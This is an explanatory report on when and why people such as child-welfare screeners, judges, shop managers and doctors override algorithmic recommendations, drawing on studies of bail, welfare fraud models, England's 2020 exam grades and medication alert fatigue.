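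Bigman and Gray attribute part of the objection to a belief that machines lack a full mind. Participants rated the computers as less able to think than the humans and far less able to feel, and in most of the experiments both ratings helped explain why they found the computers less acceptable. But giving a computer an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable, even though participants then rated it as more able to feel.

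For many people, the objection depended on how accurate the computer was. When 201 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery, only 7% picked the computer if it and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, but 72% picked it if its rate was 95%. However, the accuracy gap had to be obvious. A higher success rate made no significant difference among people who rated only one decision-maker.

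Participants were also more willing to let a computer advise than decide. Of 100 people asked about the surgery, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone. Chicago Booth, reporting on Dietvorst and Bartels's research, suggests that organisations consider giving a human the final say in decisions with a clear moral impact, partly because people will find the result more acceptable. They might find it just as acceptable if the human approved every recommendation.

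Dietvorst and Bartels tested whether people object more to machines in moral decisions than in other decisions, which Bigman and Gray did not do. They offered a different explanation, suggesting that people expect algorithms to *maximise*, or choose whatever is expected to produce the best result on a predefined measure, and find this inappropriate for moral decisions. The threshold rule works this way, because it minimises expected cost. Someone with this objection would dislike the rule at any cost ratio.

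In the first study, 707 people considered seven decisions made by a health insurer, and for each one they thought an algorithm would be more likely than a human employee to maximise. In the second, 706 people imagined that their insurer was about to give one of these decisions to an algorithm, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to switch to another company. The average was 1.81 when the algorithm would choose who received advertisements and 3.38 when it would decide whether to cover a prescribed medicine. People said they were more likely to leave when the decision involved their moral convictions (the averages for the seven decisions had a correlation of 0.93).

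Dietvorst and Bartels found that people preferred a human to an algorithm more strongly when they saw a decision as a moral one, even though they were told that both were equally accurate. About 400 people considered allocation decisions ranging from who should get shop coupons to whom a helicopter should rescue from a flood. Moral decisions tend to have higher stakes, but the pattern held after the researchers accounted for how important people thought the decision was.

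The last study directly tested the role of maximising. In it, 1,605 people said how likely they would be to leave an insurer if a new employee or an algorithm took over decisions about covering medicines. Some also read that the new decision-maker would be trained to weigh only measurable costs and benefits.

| Who decides | No mention of training | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
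| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training made people much less tolerant of the employee but only slightly less tolerant of the algorithm, which fits the idea that they already expected an algorithm to maximise. It also roughly halved the gap between the two, from 0.81 to 0.42. The remaining gap suggests that people had other objections to the algorithm, or that they expected even a trained employee to make exceptions. The insurer's "costs and benefits" could also have meant its own profits, so some participants may have objected to putting money before patients, and might have accepted an algorithm that maximised patients' health.

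Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 people in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. Participants expected AI systems that give moral advice to be more utilitarian, meaning more focused on maximising overall welfare, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers.

Participants in these studies answered questions about hypothetical decisions, and none was responsible for a real case. The results show that moral objections can persist when accuracy is equal, but not how often those objections lead professionals to override a recommendation.

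### Disagreeing with what a tool predicts

In child welfare, people disagree even about which harm *p* refers to, which the example of the judge assumes is agreed. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes research that, like the study by Cheng and colleagues, found a mismatch between what the Allegheny tool predicts and what call screeners are trying to decide.

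De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the county introduced the tool partly for cases where a call reveals too little about a child's immediate or "long-arc" risk. A high score for foster care placement within two years can therefore be accurate even if the child is in no danger today.

A screener who overrides such a score may think foster care is a poor measure of harm, because agencies sometimes remove children who would have been safe at home. A better measure could resolve that objection, but it would not satisfy a screener who thinks the decision to investigate should be based on what someone has alleged, not on what a family might experience two years from now.

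Workers sometimes know too little about a tool to say which kind of objection they have. They can distrust a score without knowing what goal they are rejecting. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reviews interviews that Kawakami and colleagues conducted with Allegheny's screeners. The screeners received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a collaborative "game" of learning more about it.

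Workers can also object on moral grounds to the information a tool uses. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) discusses child-welfare tools that use how well a family cooperates with caseworkers to predict maltreatment, rather than to assess whether the agency's own help is working. As with the ten-year-old prison term, a worker could object to this even if it did help to predict harm. The review also notes that researchers increasingly favour tools that help workers build on a family's strengths over tools that predict its failures.

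*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms. It also notes that two researchers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, analyzed the ethics of the Allegheny tool before the county began using it. A screener who rejects the tool's goals may therefore be rejecting a deliberate choice by the county.

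### When overrides defeat a chosen policy

But overrides may also let front-line workers replace values chosen by people with the authority to set policy. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish a *strategic decision-maker*, such as a politician or regulator who sets a system's long-term goals, from a *practical decision-maker*, who decides individual cases. For example, a government might want training to reach groups with low employment, while caseworkers override the algorithm to give places to whoever seems most likely to find a job. Each override may look sensible, but together they defeat the policy. If caseworkers can override without limit, the government no longer controls which values the decisions serve.

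The researchers simulated this conflict with a standard dataset of 506 Boston-area housing records. A model classified homes as above or below the median value. The simulated policymaker's objectives also included keeping decisions independent of two sensitive facts about an area, the proportion of Black residents (weighted 0.5) and the property tax rate (weighted 0.25). The researchers then looked for other weights that would have produced almost the same decisions.

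A wide range of weights did so even when at most 1% of the decisions, about five in 506, could differ. Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that even a practical decision-maker with very little freedom to override can change which values a system serves. A less worrying interpretation is that the choice between very different priorities may matter little in this dataset if it changes only about five decisions.

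Another simulation shows how well-meant corrections can undermine a policy. The researchers divided the areas into two groups by the measure of Black residents, as if different caseworkers handled each, and compared three ways of deciding. Higher disparity figures mean decisions depended more on the sensitive fact.

| How decisions were made | Disparity by race | Disparity by tax rate | Accuracy |
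|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker's goals applied to everyone | 6.65 | 3.40 | 45% |
| Some decisions corrected to match the data | 7.99 | 3.56 | 55% |
| Policymaker's goals applied within each group | 5.94 | 3.88 | 48% |

Correcting decisions to match the data improved accuracy but increased both disparities. Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute this kind of effect, in a related test, to bias in the data. Applying the policymaker's goals separately within each group reduced one disparity and increased the other. Caseworkers can therefore undermine a policy even when they share its aims, because equality across a population depends on decisions they do not see.

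The simulation's numerical results are weak evidence because the differences in disparity are small compared with their margins of error, and random guessing would get about half of the classifications right. Its caseworkers were mathematical rules, so it shows how overrides could defeat a policy but doesn't measure how often real workers do this.

Tschiatschek and colleagues want policymakers to explain their goals, set clear limits on overrides and review the reasons when someone often departs from the recommendations. They acknowledge that the people choosing an algorithm may be experts acting from the top down rather than representatives carrying out a democratic decision.

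Some of the values in Allegheny County's screening tool came from its developers. Gerchick and colleagues, cited by Saxena and Guha, argue that the developers' design decisions are in effect policy choices made without democratic oversight. The developers combined risk scores for a whole household, so a family can appear "risky by association". A screener who disregards a score raised by one relative's record may be rejecting a technical choice that no voter or elected official considered. But the screener is also unelected, and another screener might have sent an investigator in response to the same call.

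## When do people override to keep the trust of those affected?

A manager at a chain of car-parts shops can overrule the software that recommends what each shop should stock. Suppose the manager leaves out a sensor that the software recommended for an independently owned shop. The manager may think the owner will stop cooperating if the chain keeps sending parts he doesn't believe he needs. The manager may also want to stop the owner's complaints, or fear being blamed if the sensor is still on the shelf next year. The chain's records wouldn't show which of these reasons led to the override.

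The manager's motive determines what would change the decision. A manager who cares whether the owner can accept the decision would stock the sensor if a good explanation persuaded the owner. One who is giving in to pressure would stock it if the owner could no longer cause trouble, even if he remained unconvinced. One who fears blame would stock it if head office took responsibility for unsold parts.

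### Pressure from shop owners

Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole studied overrides at a car-parts retailer and describe the results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. The company supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average shop has room for only about 25,000. A model predicts which parts will sell, and a few managers can override its recommendations for thousands of shops.

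In the product category the researchers examined, managers overrode about 48% of recommendations. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions were probably mistaken overrides, which would be about four in five overrides. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they could possibly have improved.

Managers overrode the model about as often for independent shops as for company-owned ones, but more of their overrides for independent shops were downward, meaning that they declined to stock a part the model had recommended. Downward overrides made up 37% of the total for independent shops and 7% for company-owned ones. Managers reported that independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. The downward overrides gave these owners what they wanted, but the researchers found that these overrides made stocking decisions worse, because many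 of the rejected parts would probably have sold.

The researchers treat this as a response to pressure. The direction of the overrides fits that explanation, but managers trying to keep the owners' goodwill would override in the same direction.

The owners may also have been right to turn down parts, given their own interests. An owner who is short of cash may worry more than the chain does about unsold parts, and so refuse a part even if both believe the model. The researchers suggest selling to owners on consignment, which generally means that a shop pays for a part only once it sells. If the owners then welcomed the recommendations, their main objection was probably to the financial risk.

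Discretion did improve decisions where the model had little useful data. Managers predicted demand better than the model when a product was new or its sales were volatile, and they were slightly more likely to override it in those cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary by the accounting body that sponsored the research, reports that the value of an override depended heavily on whether staff could gather information the model could not capture. Specialists in stock planning made worse decisions than generalists.

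### A recommendation as cover for judges

Fear of blame can affect judges because the public sees only some of their mistakes. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released.

A recommendation to release reduces the blame a judge faces if the release turns out to be a mistake. The bail model of McLaughlin and Spiess instead adds a penalty for mistakes made against advice. Let *a* again be the loss from jailing someone harmless and *b* the loss from releasing someone who offends or fails to appear, and let *s* be the blame that the recommendation removes. The highest risk at which the judge will release someone rises from *a*/(*a* + *b*) to *a*/(*a* + *b* − *s*). If *a* is 1, *b* is 3 and *s* is 1, it rises from 25% to 33%. The judge now releases a defendant with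 a risk of 30%, even though the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for this effect in Kentucky. Court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how officers calculated the scores. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

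With this recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a starting point of 31%, across about 131,000 cases. The risk levels were already available, which suggests that recommendations affect judges' decisions in ways other than telling them about risk.

The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, and this could explain part of that rise. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants on either side of each cut-off, before and after the law. The table shows how much more often judges released defendants without money bail when their scores were just below the cut-off.

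| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (recommendation stops here) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The second row suggests that judges were already consulting the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law, because the gap then was 80% of the gap afterwards. Albright used this figure to work out how much of the 6.2-point change could have come from judges hearing the levels for the first time, which left between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Just above the cut-off, judges released only 16% of people without money bail, so the recommendation made leniency about 30–40% more likely in these marginal cases.

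Lenient decisions also rose by 14 to 15 points, from 66%, for people facing minor charges with a score of zero, even though a judge could see that they were low-risk without hearing a label.

These results show that the recommendation changed decisions without giving judges much new information, but Albright infers rather than observes that judges feared blame less. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. On the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes the results as consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame.

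### Judges before an election

Blame matters more to a judge who is about to stand for reelection. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail hearings around competitive partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 cases between November 2016 and July 2019 and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection in 2017. The algorithm recommended jail in about 20% of cases, but 67% of the defendants in those cases were free at some point before their cases ended.

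Just before the election, judges who were up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The online appendix by Angelova and colleagues compares features of the two groups of judges' cases, such as risk scores and the number of charges, to check whether a change in the defendants could explain the pattern.

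The timing suggests that judges were protecting themselves. A judge who had come to trust the algorithm, or had decided that the public deserved more caution, would have had no reason to change back after the vote. Following the algorithm more closely barely changed how many defendants offended or missed court. That is somewhat surprising, since NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that most judges in a US city did not outperform the algorithm there. But election pressure made judges more willing to follow one kind of recommendation, which need not have helped them recognise which overrides were mistaken.

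Judges became more lenient in Kentucky, where the recommendation was to release, and harsher before the elections, when the recommendation was to detain. Protection from blame can explain both changes, because a judge who made a mistake by following the recommendation was less exposed to blame than one who made the same mistake without its support.

### How jurors judge a doctor who departs from advice

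Doctors have similar worries about malpractice. All ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said that doctors might rely on an AI system without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. One said of prescribing, "it's still 100% on me". But another worried that recording a decision to reject the system's advice could also create legal trouble.

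Experiments with mock jurors suggest that following the advice is usually safer. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 lay people in the United States, 1,358 in Germany and 248 German doctors. The researchers included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US courts commonly leave the question to a jury.

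The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, so the two rows in each pair differ only in what the AI advised.

| What the doctor did | US lay people | German lay people | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
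| Gave the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The AI's support raised US participants' ratings by 0.42 points, whether the doctor gave a standard or nonstandard dose. Among German doctors, it raised ratings by 0.76 points when the dose was nonstandard and by 0.24 points when it was standard, though the smaller difference could be chance. Among German lay people, the effect was larger for the standard dose and reliable only for that dose. A doctor who overrides the AI would therefore be judged least favorably when also departing from standard care.

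Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so most of these overrides still looked fairly reasonable. The participants also judged alone, without lawyers, competing experts or other jurors to persuade them.

How a doctor reaches a decision can affect how jurors judge it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The extra reading changed nothing for the patient, but it gave jurors evidence that the radiologist had formed an independent view.

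An earlier experiment by members of the same team, with more than 1,300 participants, found that people held a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, who led that study, warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had not used AI. The team also found that jurors were more forgiving when they learned how often the AI made errors.

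Lawsuits usually follow harm, so the blame falls mainly on overrides that go wrong. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm gets little credit, because the patient just goes home. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of further tests.

Doctors can reduce the risk of overriding a recommendation by writing down their reasons. In Kusterbeck (2023), *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?*, specialists advise emergency physicians to record why a recommendation does not suit a particular patient, such as when the software recommends a pregnancy test for someone who has had a hysterectomy. If the doctor turns out to be wrong, the record makes the mistake look like an error of judgment rather than carelessness. It also shows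 that the doctor thought about the patient, which a doctor who accepts every recommendation for legal safety would find harder to show.

### Whether patients accept the decision

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) cites earlier research on why patients resist medical AI. People believed that AI performs worse than doctors, can't be held accountable for errors and overlooks their individual needs. They also felt they understood a doctor's decision better than a machine's. Giving a doctor the final say seems to address most of these concerns, and in Bigman and Gray's surgery example, most people wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation.

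But patients may be less happy when the doctor overrides the algorithm. Madanay and colleagues asked 1,606 US adults to imagine they had been scanned for lung cancer. The radiologist recommended either waiting six months for another scan or having a more detailed one immediately. Some participants also saw an AI system's recommendation, which either matched the radiologist's or differed from it.

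| Recommendations | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) | Chose what the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait | 4.57 | 7.45 | 63% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 4.55 | 7.55 | 63% |
| Radiologist: scan now; AI: wait | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: scan now | 4.01 | 6.82 | 48% |

People lost confidence in radiologists only when the radiologists recommended less testing than the AI did. When a radiologist and the AI agreed, people trusted the radiologist no more than one who worked alone.

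Wanting the immediate scan could be reasonable. The AI in the last row estimated the chance of cancer at 5–15%, the radiologist estimated it at 1–2%, and participants had no way to know which was right. A cautious patient could want the scan and still think well of the radiologist. But participants also rated the radiologist lower, so the disagreement seems to have damaged their opinion of the radiologist as well as of the advice.

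Participants' general attitudes to medicine affected how they judged the radiologist. About 40% preferred active treatment, and they were especially critical of a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI. About 19% preferred to avoid treatment unless it was clearly necessary. They objected to a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI, but didn't show a matching preference for one who recommended less.

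A radiologist who wants to keep patients' confidence therefore has a motive to override the AI by doing more than it recommends, but not by doing less. Fear of a lawsuit gives her the same motive. When she orders a scan she thinks is unnecessary, neither the patient nor an auditor can easily tell whether she did it to reassure the patient or to protect herself.

Explaining an override to patients could help physicians keep patients' trust and protect themselves against legal claims. Physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted AI tools to help them explain their reasoning to patients, for instance by showing the recommendation alongside a trend in the patient's data and the likely results of other treatments. They also wanted to record that they had given the explanation, in case of a legal claim. Madanay and colleagues did not test whether an explanation would have restored confidence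 in the radiologist.

### England's 2020 examination grades

Sometimes an organisation loses public confidence in so many decisions at once that overriding individual ones cannot restore it. In March 2020, the British government cancelled school examinations in England because of the covid-19 pandemic, including A-levels, which largely decide who goes to which university. Ofqual, the examinations regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

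Ofqual expected the teachers' estimates to be generous and used a statistical model to keep national results close to those of earlier years. For larger groups of students, the model took a school's grades in a subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam results. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. The teachers' estimated grades counted only in small groups, where there were too few past results to be a reliable guide.

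Students received their A-level results on 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates and about 2% were higher. Nationally, about 28% of grades were A or A*, the top two, compared with 25% in 2019. The model had come close to its target, but a strong student at a school with weak past results could lose a university place because of how earlier students there had done.

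The government first tried to deal with the complaints case by case. Just before results day, it promised that students could appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and suspended them within hours. On 17 August, after student protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model's downgrades and gave everyone the higher of the two grades. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%.

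The reversal is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. Without examinations, nobody could check which grade a particular student deserved, but a jump of 13 percentage points in one year is unlikely to reflect better students. Ministers were also under heavy political pressure, so the decision cannot be attributed to concern for students' trust alone.

Still, many of the students objected that their grades depended partly on what other people had done at the same school, and better predictions would not have resolved that complaint. People expect a grade to reflect what the student has done. Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, later told members of Parliament that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would ever accept the approach.

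### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to earn trust in advance, but its model then did not work as intended. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project, called Smart Check, in 2025. The city wanted the model to identify welfare applications that needed investigation for possible fraud or error. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems and treat applicants more fairly than its caseworkers did.

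Developers trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality and gender. The first version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers gave some training cases more weight to correct this, and tests then showed a much smaller difference. The city also hired outside consultants and asked a council that represents benefit recipients for its views. The council's members objected to the project.

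In 2023, the city tried Smart Check on real applications for three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

The trial had removed the main argument for continuing, so Amsterdam would have had good reason to stop even if every resident had trusted the model. The council's objections may have made the decision easier. In England, by contrast, the government withdrew grades that were close to its statistical target because people would not accept them.

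### Why governments cancel systems

Mixed reasons like Amsterdam's seem to be common. *Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had cancelled or paused. The most common reason was doubt about whether the system worked. Protest by civil society groups, critical press coverage and legal action were also frequent, and many cancellations had more than one cause. Los Angeles County and Illinois likewise dropped child welfare tools over both errors and opacity.

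These reasons are difficult to separate because they cause one another. A journalist may discover that a model makes mistakes, which leads to protests, a lawsuit and an official review. The agency may then cite poor performance when it cancels the model, although it might have kept using it if nobody had noticed the mistakes. An agency may also prefer to describe a political defeat as a technical one. Researchers can only study the cancellations they hear about, so cases that attracted protest or press coverage are probably over-represented.

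### When lost trust is a reason to stop

The case for stopping an accurate system is strongest when it depends on people's cooperation. Suppose a screening programme with AI would catch 90 cancers in every 100 among people who follow its advice, but only 60% of patients follow it. It catches 54. A programme without AI that would catch 80, and that 75% of patients follow, catches 60. In general, the less accurate programme does more good if

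*q*₂/*q*₁ > *p*₁/*p*₂

where *p*₁ and *q*₁ are the accuracy and uptake with AI, and *p*₂ and *q*₂ are the same figures without it. Here the ratio of uptake is 1.25 and the ratio of accuracy is 1.125. The calculation assumes that dropping the AI would actually bring patients back, which a hospital would need to test. It also leaves out cheaper remedies, such as explaining the advice better.

This argument does not apply to examination grades, because students cannot decline to be graded. Distrust mattered in that case because it drew attention to a defect in the method, which judged students partly by their schools. A government could reasonably stop using such a method even if most people had never noticed the defect.

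Public anger alone is a weaker reason to override, since the people who protest may not be the only ones affected. The students who gained from England's reversal were easy to identify, but the argument did not yet include those who would apply to university the following year and compete with people who had deferred their places. In the car-parts chain, pleasing the owners could leave a customer without the part they needed.

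People can also distrust a model because of a false belief about it. If welfare applicants wrongly believe that a model uses their nationality, the city can publish the model's inputs and let outsiders check them. Withdrawing the model instead would return the decisions to caseworkers, whose biases may be harder to see.

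## Why do clinicians override so many alerts?

Doctors override most of the warnings they get from prescribing software. Many don't matter for the patient, but a doctor who has dismissed hundreds of warnings can also dismiss one that matters. Hospitals' records of overrides seldom mention conflicts over values, partly because the software rarely offers them as a reason for overriding.

### From the rule to the signed order

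A medication alert starts with a rule that compares a new prescription with the patient's record. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied one set of rules at 36 primary care practices linked to two teaching hospitals in Boston. The rules covered drugs that can harm the kidneys and drugs that build up in the body when the kidneys work poorly. The software estimated each patient's *creatinine clearance*, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, using the Cockcroft–Gault equation:

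clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

Weight is in kilograms, blood creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre, and clearance is in millilitres per minute. For women, the equation multiplies the result by 0.85.

Suppose a 78-year-old woman weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 0.9. Her estimated clearance is about 49. The system's threshold for metformin, a diabetes drug, was 50, so renewing her prescription would have triggered an alert. If the laboratory had reported 0.85 instead, her clearance would have been about 52 and her doctor would have seen no alert.

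A *soft stop* interrupts the doctor but allows the order to go ahead. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, describe soft stops at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. When an alert appeared, the doctor could cancel the order, modify it or override the alert. A doctor who overrode it had to select a reason from a menu and then saw a box for typing an explanation. One option on the menu was "no overridden reason selected", so doctors could override an alert without explaining why.

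A *hard stop* prevents the doctor from continuing with the order. A *passive alert* appears as text or a flag beside the order. It doesn't interrupt the doctor, who can sign without responding to it or even noticing it.

### Why override rates vary so much

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across the studies. The average share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4%, in the Boston kidney study, to 100%. For some individual types of alert, the share was even lower. The table shows the lowest and highest results from the individual studies.

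| Type of alert | Lowest share of overrides judged appropriate | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% | 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Dose | 44% | 89% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% | 84% |

Some types of alert are irrelevant more often than others. Many allergy alerts, for example, appear because the prescribed drug is related to one the patient has reacted to. In one study that Poly and colleagues cite, only about a tenth of allergy alerts involved both a definite match with the patient's recorded allergy and a potentially life-threatening reaction.

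The type of alert doesn't explain all the variation, since the lowest and highest figures for drug interactions both came from intensive care units. Studies also used different criteria and selected overrides in different ways. Working conditions may matter too. In a study of alerts about drugs that doctors should not prescribe together, emergency department staff overrode 94% of alerts, compared with 57% for staff on general wards.

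Hospitals also choose which alerts to switch on. The Boston practices had turned off alerts for mild kidney problems to spare doctors the less important ones. In Riyadh, doctors placed 5.1 million medication orders in two and a half years, received 4.4 million alerts, and overrode 95.2% of them. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts each.

Almost 80% of the Riyadh alerts warned about duplicate drugs. To prescribe 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, a doctor had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat these as duplicates. When it did, the doctor had to dismiss several alerts to prescribe one correct dose.

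### Why most alerts can be false

Most prescribing alerts can be false even when the rule is fairly accurate, as with alarms for rare machine faults. Suppose 2% of orders are harmful, and the rule flags 90% of harmful orders (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 85% of harmless orders unflagged (its *specificity*). For 10,000 orders, the results would be as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
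| **Harmful order** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Harmless order** | 1,470 | 8,330 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 1,650 | 8,350 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,650 alerts are true, or about 11%. In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are harmful, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity, then

share of alerts that are true = *sp* ÷ [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

An override rate alone doesn't show how well a doctor tells true alerts from false ones. A doctor who could always tell them apart would override 1,470 of these alerts, or 89%, but a doctor who ignored 89% of them at random would sign about 160 harmful orders.

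An even higher override rate would reveal a problem, provided someone knew how many alerts were true. If doctors overrode 95% of these alerts, they would follow only about 80. Even if all of those were true, the doctors would still sign at least about 100 harmful orders.

Raising the specificity to 95% would cut the false alerts from 1,470 to 490, and about 27% of alerts would then be true. Poly and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for triggering alerts, which should reduce false alerts in this way. But a higher threshold will usually miss more of the harmful orders.

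*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports an even lower share of useful alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 passive alerts and considered only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant to the patient.

The researchers chose alerts for 20 medications that doctors often overrode, because they expected these alerts to be less relevant, and they left out alerts about drug interactions. The 7.3% figure therefore probably understates the share of the hospital's alerts that were useful. According to the system's log, doctors overrode 200 of the 382 alerts and followed the other 182, but the share of relevant alerts was almost the same in both groups, at 7.0% of those overridden and 7.7% of those followed.

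The log also undercounted overrides. Many doctors had removed an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again. Park and colleagues counted doing so within 48 hours as an override, which brought the total to 355. Doctors had therefore overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts they appeared to have followed.

### Alert fatigue

The reviewers in Seoul considered 92.4% of doctors' responses appropriate, but this figure mostly reflects how many irrelevant alerts the doctors overrode. The doctors responded appropriately to only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. Park and colleagues suggest that they had got into the habit of overriding after seeing so many irrelevant ones. This is *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention to warnings after many have proved irrelevant. Because the alerts were passive, some doctors may not have seen them.

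The Boston data also fit this explanation, though not perfectly. Forty prescribers who each received more than 20 kidney alerts over three years overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer overrode 70% on average. Fatigue could have caused the difference, but prescribers who saw more alerts may also have had more patients with long-standing kidney disease, whose drugs they had already considered carefully.

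If fatigue had made the most frequent overriders careless, more of their overrides should have been mistaken. Cho and colleagues compared the 25 prescribers with the most overrides in their sample to ten others who had also seen more than 20 alerts. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the first group's overrides appropriate, slightly less than the second group's 31.6%.

### How reviewers judge an override

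To decide whether an override was appropriate, researchers usually go back to the patient's chart. In Boston, six clinicians first agreed on criteria, which they revised until they reached over 90% agreement on 50 sample cases. The criteria covered three kinds of evidence:

- whether the patient's kidney function had been steadily poor over the previous six months
- whether the chart supported the reason the prescriber had given
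- whether the prescriber had tried a substitute, monitored the patient's response or adjusted the treatment

A researcher then extracted the relevant information for each override, and a physician reviewed the case. A third reviewer helped to resolve disagreements.

Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called *kappa*, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

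kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers each call 90% of overrides appropriate at random, they will agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 91% of cases, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Kappa was 0.93 in Boston and between 0.79 and 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. In Seoul, it was only 0.47 for whether alerts were relevant and 0.28 for whether doctors had responded appropriately. The Seoul reviewers may still have agreed on most cases, because kappa can be low when nearly all the answers fall into one category. A high kappa means that reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be poor.

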